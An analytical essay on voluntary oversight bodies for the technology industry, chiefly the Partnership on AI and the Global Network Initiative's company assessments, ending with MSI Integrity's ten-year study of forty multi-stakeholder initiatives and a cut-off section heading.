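In the early years, most of the Partnership's guidance began in working groups. Terah Lyons, the founding executive director, described these groups as the Partnership's main way of examining best practices. The first groups covered the effects of automation on workers, the fairness and transparency of AI systems, and uses in which a failure could endanger people. Members supplied the participants and some of the chairs. WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, joined in November 2018. Its programme director announced in *WITNESS joins the Partnership on AI* (Gregory, 2018) that it would co-chair a new group on AI's influence on society, beginning with the media.

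Steering committees now do similar work. Partners develop recommendations with the Partnership's researchers, who sometimes publish a draft for public comment before the final version. Partners can then pilot the guidance or adopt it. The Partnership lists these as ways of taking part, alongside attending meetings, rather than as conditions of membership, so a company can help write a recommendation and then not follow it.

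The *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, which the Partnership published in April 2019, dealt with software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges use the score to help decide whom to release before trial. California had passed a law in 2018 to replace cash bail with a system based on such tools, though voters later rejected the law.

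The Partnership's staff wrote the report after consulting experts from member organisations. It set out ten requirements for jurisdictions to address before they used the tools any further, and described most of them as unfulfilled. The first was that the training data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict. Arrest records, for example, partly measure where the police patrol, so a tool trained on them may give higher scores to people from heavily policed districts who are no more likely to commit a crime. Others were that researchers must be able to examine a tool's design and data, defendants must be able to challenge its predictions, and jurisdictions must keep auditing it after they introduce it. The requirements applied mainly to public authorities and toolmakers, so most member companies did not have to act on them.

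The Partnership asked more of companies in its 2023 framework for synthetic media (images, video and audio generated or altered by AI). It developed the framework over about a year with start-ups, social media platforms, news organisations, campaign groups and academics, and took public comments. The recommendations cover developing, creating and sharing synthetic media. The first supporters included Adobe, OpenAI, TikTok, the BBC and WITNESS.

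Unlike ordinary partners, each supporter of the framework must provide a case study of how it applied the practices, which the Partnership then publishes. By the end of 2024 it had published 16. The first set dealt with transparency, consent, and the line between harmful and responsible uses. The second dealt with "direct disclosure", which means using a label or other signal to tell an audience that AI has made or changed what they are seeing. Google and two non-profit organisations, Meedan and Code for Africa, supplied the final round in 2025, bringing the number of contributing supporters to 18.

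Companies that published ethics guidelines between 2016 and 2020 seldom had to explain publicly how they had handled a particular case. The framework's supporters must do so, and the Partnership has used their explanations to draft recommendations for policymakers. But each supporter describes its own conduct, and a study of one case cannot show how often a company follows the same practices elsewhere. It is also unclear how much the framework changed the companies' practices, since many already had policies on manipulated media.

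### Why Access Now joined and why it left

Access Now already had doubts about ethics as a policy tool when it joined the Partnership, about a year before it resigned. It wrote at the time that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and needed binding safeguards and enforcement alongside them. It hoped to develop evidence-based best practices, help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harm to human rights, and defend the inclusion of groups at risk. It also called for a balance of business and civil society representatives. One of its staff, Fanny Hidvegi, was already a member of the EU's expert group on AI.

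In its resignation letter, Access Now thanked the Partnership for "a good learning experience" and said it still supported dialogue between companies and other groups. It complained about the role of civil society, the conduct of companies and the content of the publications, but did not accuse anyone of bad faith.

Access Now found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play within PAI". It gave no examples, and the Partnership's formal structure suggests otherwise, since non-profits made up more than half of the partners and held half of the board seats. However, seats and membership numbers are poor measures of influence. Access Now also complained that the Partnership had not encouraged companies to consult civil society systematically, and a balanced board does not by itself make companies do so. VentureBeat (2020) noted that the Partnership named its members but rarely disclosed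 which of them had contributed to a policy paper, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a rights group's objections had changed the text.

Access Now "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Lyons replied that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She gave the example of Facebook and Microsoft, which had taken part in a competition, overseen by the Partnership, to build software for detecting deepfakes. She also said that the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies dealt with these problems internally, but declined to name them.

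Lyons's reply does little to refute the complaint. A company can enter a research competition without changing any product or contract, and no one can check a change at an unnamed company. But Access Now was one member reporting what it had observed in about a year, and it could not have seen some internal changes. The later case studies on synthetic media provide better evidence than either side had in 2020, though they cover only one subject.

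Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and red lines, including a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It considered these technologies fundamentally incompatible with human rights. The Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition for policymakers and the public but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Lyons explained that the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact and would not always be best placed to take a stance. Instead, it tried to inform the debate and help its members discuss the subject directly.

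Both sides therefore agreed on the facts of this last complaint, but not on whether a rights group should spend time on a body that informs a debate without taking a side. Governments were becoming more willing to ban facial recognition in 2020, and Access Now concluded that it could achieve more by campaigning for bans.

### Why a body with company members rarely recommends a ban

Amazon and Microsoft, both founding members of the Partnership on AI, were among the best-known vendors of facial recognition. Suppose one member of such a body sells the technology to the police and another wants to outlaw it. They may agree that the police should test the software for accuracy, train their officers and publish how often they use it. The vendor can meet these conditions and keep its police customers, but it would lose them under a ban. If the body publishes only what both members accept, it will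 recommend the conditions or say nothing.

A failure to agree also favors the vendor, which can keep selling the technology while the discussion goes on. The rights groups get nothing until it ends. Giving both sides the same number of votes does not remove this advantage, because the vendor can often do without the decision that the rights groups need.

The Partnership's rules do not give companies a veto. Partners contribute to its decisions "but never individually dictate" them, and the staff could in theory have recommended a ban over the vendors' objections. However, Lyons described the process as an attempt to reach consensus among diverse voices. The Partnership also relies on companies to pay annual contributions and adopt its guidance voluntarily. If it called for a ban, the vendors could ignore the recommendation or leave, which would reduce the Partnership's funding and its access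 to the companies it wanted to influence. For these reasons, its staff could reasonably decide against a ban even if no company threatened them.

Companies do sometimes give up a product, and may even welcome a legal ban that also binds their competitors. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon and Microsoft announced moratoriums on selling facial recognition to US police forces, and IBM withdrew from the general facial recognition market. All three were members of the Partnership, but they acted under public pressure and went further than it had recommended.

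VentureBeat summarised the Partnership's position in its criminal justice report as opposition to algorithms in pretrial risk assessment. Having companies as members had therefore not prevented the Partnership from severely criticising a technology. But the best-known pretrial tools came from outside the membership. Northpointe, now called Equivant, sold COMPAS, and a foundation established by Laura and John Arnold developed the Public Safety Assessment. The Partnership took no firm position on a technology that two of its leading members sold, although it had taken one on pretrial tools, which its leading members did not depend on.

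This pattern would be expected if commercial interests limited the Partnership's recommendations, but two cases cannot prove that they did. Researchers had studied the faults of pretrial tools for years, and California's law had made the subject urgent. Lyons's explanation, that the Partnership chose the issues on which it could have the most effect, might account for both decisions. Even on pretrial tools, the report did not recommend a permanent ban. Many of the experts consulted thought that no court could justly detain someone on a score alone, without an individual hearing, but the ten requirements still allowed for the use of better tools.

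Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, which belongs to the Partnership, gave a harsher account of such work in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, an essay published by The Intercept in December 2019. Ochigame argued that technology companies had promoted and funded research on ethical AI in order to avoid legally enforceable restrictions, and treated the Partnership as part of that effort. The essay distinguishes three possible outcomes for a controversial technology:

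1. no legal regulation, so that ethical principles remain voluntary
2. moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments but does not seriously reduce profits
3. restrictive regulation that curbs or bans the technology

Ochigame argues that companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third. The ten requirements for pretrial tools could lead to either the second or the third. If developers can meet them by improving the data and publishing the design, the result is moderate regulation. If no tool trained on existing police and court records can meet them, they amount to a ban in practice.

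Ochigame wrote as an insider, so the essay is valuable testimony but describes only part of the field. It is easy to believe that the companies preferred moderate rules, but harder to show that their money caused researchers to prefer them too, because many researchers would favour technical improvements anyway. There is also a simpler explanation for the Partnership's silence on facial recognition. Its members disagreed openly, and those that wanted a ban were as free as the vendors to publish their views.

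### The groups that stayed and what the Partnership produced

Other rights groups reached a different conclusion from Access Now. VentureBeat pointed out that the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had led or supported campaigns for facial recognition bans in US cities, state legislatures and Congress while they were members of the Partnership. Membership evidently did not require them to soften their demands. A group with enough staff could campaign for a ban outside the Partnership and work within it to influence companies on subjects where they might agree.

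The ACLU has been particularly close to the Partnership. Carol Rose, who ran the ACLU's Massachusetts branch, sat on the Partnership's board from at least 2017 to 2023 and chaired the committee that nominated new directors. She said the Partnership's mission was to ensure that AI would "enhance and protect, rather than threaten, human rights and civil liberties". Bhandari, also of the ACLU, joined the board in 2024. The partner list for 2025 includes the ACLU, WITNESS, the free expression group Article 19, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Upturn, which works on technology and justice in the US.

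However, the EFF, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch, all members in 2020, are missing from that list. The Partnership does not give reasons, and an organisation may leave because of its budget or priorities rather than in protest. Rights groups have also left similar bodies, as the EFF did with the Global Network Initiative in 2013. The continued membership of some respected groups shows that they consider the Partnership worth their time, but not that companies have changed.

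The Partnership's most widely used product may be the AI Incident Database, which it announced in November 2020, a month after Access Now resigned. The database collects reports of safety, fairness and other real-world problems that AI systems have caused, so that developers can learn from them. Anyone can submit a report, and researchers and journalists can search the database for repeated failures. In 2022 the project moved to an independent non-profit organisation.

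A public database of incidents is useful even to people who distrust the Partnership, and companies could accept it because it did not require them to withdraw any product. It also helps injured people show that what happened to them was not an isolated error. But it gives no one the power to investigate a company or order it to compensate anyone.

Public authorities have also used the Partnership's work. In 2024 the US Department of Labor, the State Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues voluntary technical guidance, cited its publications. In its early years, the Partnership said on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page that it was not a lobbying organisation but intended to be a resource for policymakers. It now holds policy forums with government officials and has contributed to the discussion of the code of practice that accompanies the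 EU's AI Act. This contact with governments can make voluntary recommendations more influential, especially if a legislature or regulator makes them mandatory. Companies also benefit from this route because they help write the recommendations.

### The five questions

The Partnership's staff set its standards with advice from the partners, following a strategy that its mixed board approves. No single company can rewrite the guidance the way Google rewrote its own AI principles, and rights groups can object to a draft before it is published. However, each company decides for itself whether to adopt the final version.

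The Partnership on AI's standards vary in precision. Its *Tenets* are eight statements that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold". One includes a commitment to oppose AI technologies that "would violate international conventions or human rights". Read strictly, this is a red line, but the tenets give nobody the job of deciding whether a technology crosses it. Access Now believed that facial recognition for mass surveillance crossed it, and on that view a member that sold the technology for this purpose was acting against the tenets. The Partnership took no position, so the vendors never had to answer the charge. The synthetic media framework is easier to apply, because an outsider can often see whether a company has labelled an altered video.

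No independent assessor checks whether partners follow the tenets or the guidance. The closest equivalent is the set of case studies in which the framework's supporters report on themselves. Journalists and other members can compare a company's study with its conduct, but they have no right to inspect its systems or records.

The Partnership's published governance rules cover how an organisation joins and what companies pay, but they include no procedure for investigating a partner or expelling it for a breach. The main penalty available is bad publicity. In 2020 that publicity came from Access Now, which could criticise the companies collectively only by drawing attention to its own departure. The criticism fell mostly on the Partnership rather than on any company.

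A person harmed by a partner's product cannot get a remedy directly from the Partnership, whose governance rules provide no complaint procedure of the kind Principle 30 of the UN Guiding Principles calls for. If the police arrest a woman because a partner's facial recognition software confused her with a suspect, she can report the case to the Incident Database, and the Partnership's publications may help her lawyer explain what went wrong. To have the arrest declared unlawful or to receive compensation, she would have to sue the police or the vendor under national law. To stop the police from using the software on anyone else, she would need a court order or a statutory ban, such as the limits the EU has since placed on some biometric uses.

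## The Global Network Initiative and its company assessments

Technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008. Unlike the Partnership on AI, which does not inspect its members, GNI has an outside assessor examine each member company every two to three years. The assessor reviews how the company has handled government demands that affect its users' freedom of expression and privacy. GNI takes its standard from international human rights law instead of its own list of values. If voluntary oversight can protect rights in the technology industry, GNI should provide some of the best evidence.

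MSI Integrity's profile *Global Network Initiative* (2017) traces GNI to the alleged complicity of major technology companies in violations of privacy and free expression in China and other countries. In the best-known case, Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities account information that helped them convict the journalist Shi Tao, who received a ten-year prison sentence in 2005 for emailing details of a censorship order abroad. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo then spent about two years negotiating with campaigners, academics and investors.

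Company members commit to principles and to more detailed guidelines on applying them. Suppose the police order an email provider to hand over a user's messages. The provider should ask for a written order that states its legal basis, interpret the order as narrowly as it can, keep a record and, where appropriate, challenge the order in court. It may follow all these steps and still have to hand over the messages. The principles also cover orders to remove content or shut down a network. They do not cover discrimination, so they would not help an applicant wrongly rejected by recruitment software.

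### How an assessment works

After a year of membership, a company reports to GNI's board on its own progress, and independent assessments follow. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) describes the procedure for the current cycle, the fifth.

GNI accredits and trains the assessors, who must be independent of the companies they assess. According to the *GNI Annual Report 2024*, 13 assessors were accredited for a cycle covering 14 companies. Each company picks its assessor from this pool and negotiates and pays the fee. Company auditors work under a similar arrangement, and its well-known weakness is that an assessor known for being strict may attract fewer clients. GNI has some protection against this because it controls accreditation and its board can rule on any new doubt about an assessor's independence.

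The assessor first reviews the company's systems, asking who is responsible for human rights, how staff identify risks in new products and countries, and what they do when a government makes a demand. The assessor then uses case studies, typically eight, to see whether staff followed those systems. GNI suggests that four should concern particular government demands, two about expression and two about privacy, and that at least two should concern due diligence. The selection should include demands the company resisted as well as those it obeyed.

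Rights groups and other non-company members propose cases, but the company and the assessor make the final choice. If they leave out a proposed case, the assessor must list it in the report and explain why. A company may therefore be able to keep an embarrassing case out of the sample, but the reviewers will hear about it. The participants choose cases for what they can teach, not at random, so the results cannot show how often a company follows its own rules.

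The company may write the first draft of most of the report, including most of each case study. The assessor checks the draft against original documents and interviews with the staff involved, and remains responsible for the final content. Only the assessor may write the sections on the company's strengths, weaknesses and progress since the last assessment.

Companies can withhold information because a law forbids disclosure, or to protect legal privilege, users' privacy, contracts or their competitive position. They must describe these limits as specifically as they can, and the assessor must state whether the remaining evidence was sufficient. The report includes non-public information only with the company's permission, so it may omit things the assessor knows.

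### From the report to a public finding

A task force of GNI members reads each report on a secure website, where they cannot download or print it. About three weeks later they spend at least an hour questioning the company and, in the first part of the meeting, the assessor. They then decide whether the company has made a "good faith effort" to apply GNI's principles and has improved since it joined or was last assessed.

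The Global Network Initiative's voting template gives the task force 12 voters: six from companies, three from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), two academics and one investor. The company under assessment cannot vote. If the others do not reach consensus, a decision needs eight votes and the support of at least half of each group. Company representatives cannot clear another company alone, and two of the three NGO representatives can block a favourable finding. But the same threshold applies to unfavourable findings and to recommendations, so four company representatives can block those.

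GNI's board makes the final decision. In 2024 it had six directors from companies and six from the other groups, as well as an independent chair and a vice-chair.

The public learns much less than the task force. The assessor's report stays confidential. GNI's annual report gives the board's finding on each company and some general lessons, but a company can exclude any non-public information about itself. The company should also publish its own account, in a format it chooses, within six months of the annual report, and GNI asks to see the text first.

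Some of this secrecy has a good reason. In *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands*, an article for the research programme Ranking Digital Rights, Ndiwalana notes that companies that considered some information too risky to publish have used GNI to share it with rights groups. A telephone company that publicly described its arguments with a security service might endanger its local employees. But the secrecy also means that outsiders have to trust a finding without seeing the evidence for it.

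### The 2025 assessments

In November 2026, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) published the results of its assessments of Verizon, MTN, the Wikimedia Foundation, Google, Meta and Zoom. Its *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (2026) presents Verizon, Google and Meta as having built GNI's principles into their management. Verizon has a team of lawyers dedicated to human rights and requires a special legal review of high-risk demands from foreign police. Google has brought its executive human rights council into a more senior compliance body. At Meta, two senior executives jointly oversee human rights, and staff can refer difficult questions up to the chief executive.

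The other three companies had never had a GNI assessment before, and the reviewers combined praise with advice:

- Zoom had a systematic way of handling government requests, but needed a dedicated human rights team under a senior manager.
- MTN, an African mobile operator, had a practical handbook on digital rights. It should simplify the handbook for staff who are not experts and adapt it to each region.
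- The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, relies on its volunteer communities to uphold the principles. It should write down standard procedures so that it responds to governments consistently across countries.

These recommendations are sensible, because an MTN employee who receives a shutdown order from a ministry at night needs a page of clear instructions more than a statement of values. But the recommendations all concern how a company organises its work. They do not show how many demands the company refused, or what happened to the people whose data it handed over.

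GNI also looked at how companies assess the risks of AI and respond when governments intervene in it. Zoom, for example, carries out privacy impact assessments of its AI features. Such an assessment might find that a meeting assistant stores more of a conversation than the participants expect, but it need not consider rights other than privacy. Chatham House found that companies' AI assessments in general are similarly narrow.

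Ranking Digital Rights' *Digital platforms*, an outside ranking from the same year, was much less favourable to Google. It found little evidence that the company had conducted due diligence on its algorithmic systems or targeted advertising. It also criticised Google for dropping its commitments against developing AI for weapons and surveillance.

The two assessments do not necessarily contradict each other, because Ranking Digital Rights scores what companies publish, while GNI's assessors can read internal documents. Ranking Digital Rights also considered Google's disclosures relatively strong on risks connected with government regulation, which is closer to GNI's main subject. Google's decisions about which AI products to build mostly fall outside that subject, so GNI's praise for Google gives little reassurance about AI harms that involve no government demand.

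### What assessments can show about harm

A company can do serious harm even when it has good procedures for handling government demands. The Norwegian operator Telenor joined GNI in 2017. Ndiwalana reports that in 2026 Telenor admitted, in response to legal action, that it had given Myanmar's military junta call logs and location data of suspected political opponents after the 2021 coup. Activists say the disclosures led to arrests and executions. Operators in countries like Myanmar argue that refusing an order would endanger their employees or infrastructure.

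GNI's assessors may have examined these events. Because their reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether they missed the disclosures, or knew of them and concluded that Telenor had acted in good faith under extreme pressure. Either is possible under a standard that assesses effort. The admission came through the Norwegian legal system instead. Ndiwalana contrasts this with allegations that another internet provider in Myanmar had obtained censorship and surveillance technology. In that case, no legal route remained to test the company's denials.

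MTN's published reports leave out government surveillance demands to MTN Irancell, its affiliate in Iran, where the authorities violently suppressed protests and imposed a long internet blackout in 2026. MTN says its 49% stake does not allow it to influence the affiliate's management. But according to Ndiwalana, MTN's first transparency report included Iranian figures, which showed far more demands for user data than in any other country. MTN later replaced that report with a version that omitted them. GNI's praise for the company's "strong foundational commitment to digital rights" may fairly describe its policies, but it does not show how MTN Irancell's customers are treated.

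### Why two members left and what GNI changed

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, resigned from GNI in October 2013, four months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures. It had been a member for five years. US secrecy rules could prevent companies from telling other members, or even an assessor, about some of the orders they had received. The foundation no longer wanted to endorse joint statements when company members might be hiding serious compromises from it, though it blamed the US government more than the companies. It also doubted that any audit, however independent, would uncover security weaknesses that a government had secretly created.

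GNI can campaign against secrecy laws but cannot change them. The current toolkit requires assessors to report whenever missing information materially affected their work, so reviewers know the evidence is incomplete but still lack the missing information.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, an academic member, left GNI on 1 February 2016 over problems that GNI had more power to address. On the same day, GNI announced that seven telecommunications companies would become observers (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Global Network Initiative and Telecommunications Industry Dialogue join forces*). In their resignation letter, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, Labowitz and Posner (2016) called the agreement with the telecommunications companies premature. The two directors wrote that GNI first needed a shared vision, more staff and money,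 and "a credible and transparent system for evaluating company compliance with human rights standards". They saw "insufficient appetite" among the board and members for discussing these problems.

The complaint about money was understandable. GNI's members included some of the richest companies in the world, but its 2015 revenue was only $653,458, according to Wikipedia's *Global Network Initiative*.

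The seven companies became full members of GNI in March 2017, more than doubling the number of companies taking part (Global Network Initiative, 2017). The next assessment cycle covered 11 companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles* reports that GNI's board made five recommendations to four of them. The board made none to the rest, though their assessors may have made some privately.

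Larger reforms followed a strategic review that ended in 2024. Until then, only board members could take part in assessments. GNI now has a smaller board, and any member who accepts the training and confidentiality rules can join the committee that supplies its reviewers. It also staggers assessments over three years and gives assessors guidance for different kinds of business. Its membership reached 125 organisations and individual experts in 2025, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

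These reforms address the NYU centre's complaint about capacity more than its complaint about transparency. Many more members can now read an assessor's report, but the public still cannot.

### Telecom operators inside and outside GNI

Governments that want to cut off the internet usually need a telecom operator to do it, and campaigners counted a record 313 shutdowns in 2025. Operators are therefore among the companies for which GNI's standard matters most. Ranking Digital Rights assesses 12 of the largest operators, four of which belonged to GNI in 2022: MTN, Orange, Telenor and Vodafone. Ndiwalana found that only Orange and Telenor were still active members by 2026. MTN had completed its first GNI assessment only in 2025.

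Ndiwalana regards these departures as a warning sign but not yet an established trend. Ranking Digital Rights is connected to GNI through its host organisation, the World Benchmarking Alliance, which joined in 2024. But the count of GNI members is easy to check, and the article also describes the failings of companies that stayed.

The ranking offers a rough way to compare members with other operators. Five of the 12 companies publicly commit to resisting government demands that they consider inappropriate or too broad: América Móvil, MTN, Telefónica, Telenor and Vodafone. Telenor is the only current GNI member among the five, and Orange is not one of them. But MTN, Telefónica and Vodafone may have adopted or strengthened their commitments when they were members.

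Changes in the ranking are just as hard to interpret. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary*, MTN rose from sixth place in 2022 to second in 2026, a period that included its GNI assessment. América Móvil rose from seventh to third without being a member in either year. Membership may help a company improve, but it is evidently not necessary for rising in the ranking.

AppLogic Networks, formerly Sandvine, makes equipment that lets operators inspect and manage internet traffic. It joined the Global Network Initiative (GNI) as an observer in 2025 and became a full member in November 2026, according to GNI's *News & Media Releases*. In February 2024 the US government restricted exports to the company because Egypt had used its products for mass monitoring and censorship. It lifted the restrictions that October after the company promised reforms. GNI's *GNI Welcomes New Observer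 Member* (2025) praises the "impressive range of commitments" the company made in the following year. GNI may help AppLogic keep those commitments, but the export restrictions, which were binding, seem to have prompted the reforms.

### Did the assessments prepare companies for EU law?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including to fundamental rights. They must also pay for an independent audit every year, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. GNI claims its voluntary work helped members prepare for these duties. If so, supporters of voluntary bodies could argue that such work makes later laws easier to apply, even if it cannot replace them.

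The Global Network Initiative (GNI) gives two examples of companies connecting voluntary due diligence with the Act's requirements. Google added the requirements to its existing risk assessments, which GNI's principles had influenced over time. The Wikimedia Foundation based both its GNI assessment and its first risk assessment under the Act on earlier studies of its effects on human rights and on children. GNI concludes that the examples "validate" its efforts over five years to connect voluntary and mandatory due diligence.

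The claim is plausible, because a company that already has human rights staff, records of government demands and a method for assessing risk should find it easier to meet a legal duty that requires similar work. But the evidence comes from GNI's summary of the companies' own accounts, and both GNI and the companies have reasons to present the assessments as worthwhile. In 2024 GNI also started arranging related consultations for companies for a fee, and it helped to run a forum in Brussels on risk assessment under the Act.

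The Wikimedia example is particularly weak because the foundation's first GNI assessment came five years after its 2020 human rights study and so cannot have prompted it. Contact with GNI's members may still have influenced how the foundation later used the study.

A better test would compare the audits of GNI members with those of similar platforms that never joined, and account for the possibility that companies with stronger human rights teams are more likely to join. Membership does not guarantee compliance. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta, a GNI member since 2013, had breached the Act by making it too hard for users to report illegal content and contest moderation decisions. Those duties are separate from risk assessment, so the finding does not disprove GNI's claim.

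### Which AI developers belong to GNI

Google, Meta and Microsoft are members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which assessed Google and Meta in 2025 and Microsoft in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to be members, because none is among the companies that GNI names in its current cycle or the new members it announced in November 2026. Of the three companies with the strongest public models, only Google therefore seems to have opened its handling of government demands to this kind of assessment.

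The omission matters because chatbots collect the sort of information governments want. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion of this problem between GNI members and outside experts. AI companies may keep a user's prompts, whole conversations and inferences about the user, and people sometimes tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine. An AI agent connected to someone's email or browser may also have access to private messages, screenshots and passwords.

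The police can also start with a prompt and ask a company who wrote it. In one US case, a ChatGPT user shared prompts in an anonymous chat with an undercover officer, and investigators used them to seek the user's identity from OpenAI. Abdalla considers this request appropriate because it was narrow and helped solve a serious child safety case. A government could use the same method to find everyone who had asked a chatbot about a banned protest.

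A company cannot hand over conversations it has not kept, so its decisions about storage may protect users more than its response to a particular order. Assessors for the Global Network Initiative (GNI) already ask how companies reduce the risks of storing personal information, and they could ask OpenAI or Anthropic the same if those companies joined. Until then, GNI can only offer them guidance and try to persuade them. In its guidance, GNI asks companies to carry out continuing due diligence on AI and to assess human rights impacts in detail in high-risk situations, such as the launch of a new product. It also helped to organise an open letter on AI in 2026.

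### Standards, sanctions and remedies

GNI has a better way of setting its standard than a company that writes its own principles. Its members agreed on the text together, and no single company can rewrite it. States had already settled much of the substance in human rights treaties.

The individual rules of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) are precise enough for an assessor to establish whether a company broke them, for example by failing to ask for a written order or notify a user. The overall finding is much less precise, because a company can mishandle a case and still be making a good-faith effort, and GNI takes the company's size, business model and markets into account. GNI tells companies that announce their results early to avoid words such as "compliance" and "pass", neither of which the finding certifies.

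Outside assessors check the companies, but each company chooses its assessor and can withhold information, which limits the assessors' independence and access. If they find a compliance problem, the company must draw up a plan to correct it, with a timetable and a way to measure success. A company that fails to act may face a special review of 120 days, which the board can extend. Companies can reject an ordinary recommendation if they explain why. GNI cannot impose a fine or order a company to release records, and companies can leave if they dislike the process.

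Users have no part in the procedure. The assessors ask whether a company has a complaint mechanism and may examine it in a case study, but the toolkit provides no way for a harmed person to complain to GNI itself. Under Principle 30 of the UN Guiding Principles, effective mechanisms run by GNI's members could be enough. In 2025, the year of Meta's fourth GNI assessment, Access Now published a recommendation that Meta let users submit privacy complaints and appeal against moderation decisions on Messenger and WhatsApp. For a person whose location data Telenor gave to the junta, a complaint form would have come too late. Any compensation would have to come from Telenor, either voluntarily or through legal action.

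## A ten-year study of forty multi-stakeholder initiatives

Multi-stakeholder bodies have a longer record in farming, clothing and mining than in technology. MSI Integrity, a non-profit organisation that began in 2010 as a project at Harvard Law School, spent a decade studying whether these bodies, which it calls multi-stakeholder initiatives, protect the people affected by their members' business. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers forty of them, including the Global Network Initiative (GNI), and concludes that they can help companies and campaigners learn and build trust, but that nobody should rely on them to protect human rights.

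### How MSI Integrity chose and studied them

To qualify, an initiative needed more than one kind of stakeholder, such as companies and civil society groups, on its main decision-making body. It also had to set standards for its members, apply them in more than one country, and deal with matters that affect human rights. These criteria left out bodies that only hold discussions or publish optional guidance, and the Partnership on AI is not on the list. Of the forty, 33 work in farming, forestry and fishing, in mining and energy, or in consumer goods, and only one, GNI, is devoted to technology.

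The list is based on an earlier database of 45 initiatives. For MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center's *The New Regulators?* (2017), two researchers separately recorded the features of each initiative from its website, and a third resolved any differences. Ten initiatives then sent corrections or clarifications. The researchers recorded whether an initiative had a feature, such as a complaint procedure, but not whether that feature worked.

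According to its *Standard-Setting MSIs*, MSI Integrity later dropped five initiatives and collected newer data, which run to June 2019. MSI Integrity also based its conclusions on interviews with hundreds of people, more than 1,500 pages of policies and procedures, and observation of meetings. Its *Not Fit-For-Purpose Datasets* reports that 21 of the 40 initiatives responded to an invitation to check the new data.

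MSI Integrity grouped its findings into six "insights", and accepts that they may not apply equally to every initiative.

| Subject | What MSI Integrity concluded | Some of its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Initiatives became influential but are losing credibility | 16 of 23 national plans on business and human rights mention them, but several civil society groups have withdrawn |
| Participation | They entrench companies' power and leave out affected people | 13% have affected people on their governing bodies |
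| Standards | Many standards are weak or narrow | Of eight leading supply-chain initiatives, one requires a living wage by a fixed date |
| Monitoring | Their methods are inadequate for detecting abuse | Most require no unannounced inspections |
| Remedy | They are not designed to give victims an effective remedy | Three have rules requiring the victim's input when deciding on a remedy |
| Impact | There is little evidence that they protect people | Five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effects on affected people in the previous five years |

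### Boards, inspections and complaints

In 2017, nearly all the boards included both companies and civil society. Civil society was the largest group on 18 of the 43 boards with usable figures and companies on 16, so the figures do not show companies holding most of the seats. However, the most lopsided boards favoured companies, which at three initiatives had at least four times as many seats as any other group.

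MSI Integrity therefore bases its argument about corporate power mainly on what happens after the seats are filled. Civil society groups usually need companies' support to pass a reform, and they have less money and time for technical meetings. A company that opposes the reform can delay it until the groups run out of both. Access Now made a similar complaint about the Partnership on AI. Farm workers and villagers near mines seldom have a seat, and MSI Integrity doubts that civil society groups can stand in for them.

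The initiatives' formal provisions for monitoring look stronger. In 2017, 41 of the 45 initiatives evaluated their members, and 38 of those required an outside audit or assessment, but only 15 of the 41 published the results for individual members. Thirty-five initiatives could impose sanctions, but MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center did not investigate how often they did so.

For the 2020 report, MSI Integrity read the monitoring procedures of the ten oldest and ten newest initiatives. None had rules covering the full range of difficulties people face in reporting abuse, such as the risk of reprisals or an inspector who does not speak their language.

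The number of initiatives with a complaint procedure rose from 18 out of 45 in the first study to 27 out of 40 in the second. Dropping five initiatives cannot explain the rise, so either more initiatives had introduced procedures or the researchers counted differently. Of the 27, only seven disclosed the outcomes of particular complaints. Six initiatives formally offered complainants any help, and ten explained the procedure online in a language other than English, so a plantation worker could easily be entitled to complain without knowing it.

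### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

Social Accountability International, one of the forty initiatives, has a standard for working conditions called SA8000. Auditing companies inspect factories against it, and those that pass receive a certificate, which reassures the brands that buy from them. Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Pakistan, passed in 2012. According to MSI Integrity, it caught fire about three weeks later. More than 250 workers died, and Clean Clothes Campaign, a garment workers' rights group, reports that bars on the exits and windows had trapped them.

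Barred windows are much easier to see than unpaid overtime, so a competent safety inspection would very likely have found them. The campaign group Labour Behind the Label argues that social auditors lack the skills, time and incentives to detect unsafe buildings, yet tell brands in their reports that there is nothing to worry about. Human Rights Watch describes how suppliers also try to hide problems from auditors. It cites an analysis of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories, which found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, but auditors also have an obvious reason not to upset a client.

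The certificate may have made matters worse, because a brand that relied on it had less reason to send its own inspector. The workers knew about the bars, and MSI Integrity argues that initiatives should build their monitoring around what people like them know and make it safe for them to report it.

One fire cannot show how often auditors miss such dangers, but *Responsibility Outsourced* (Finnegan, 2013), a report for the US trade union federation AFL-CIO, treats Ali Enterprises as one of several failures of workplace certification. Seven months after the fire, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Clean Clothes Campaign reports that auditors had declared that site safe too.

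### What MSI Integrity recommended

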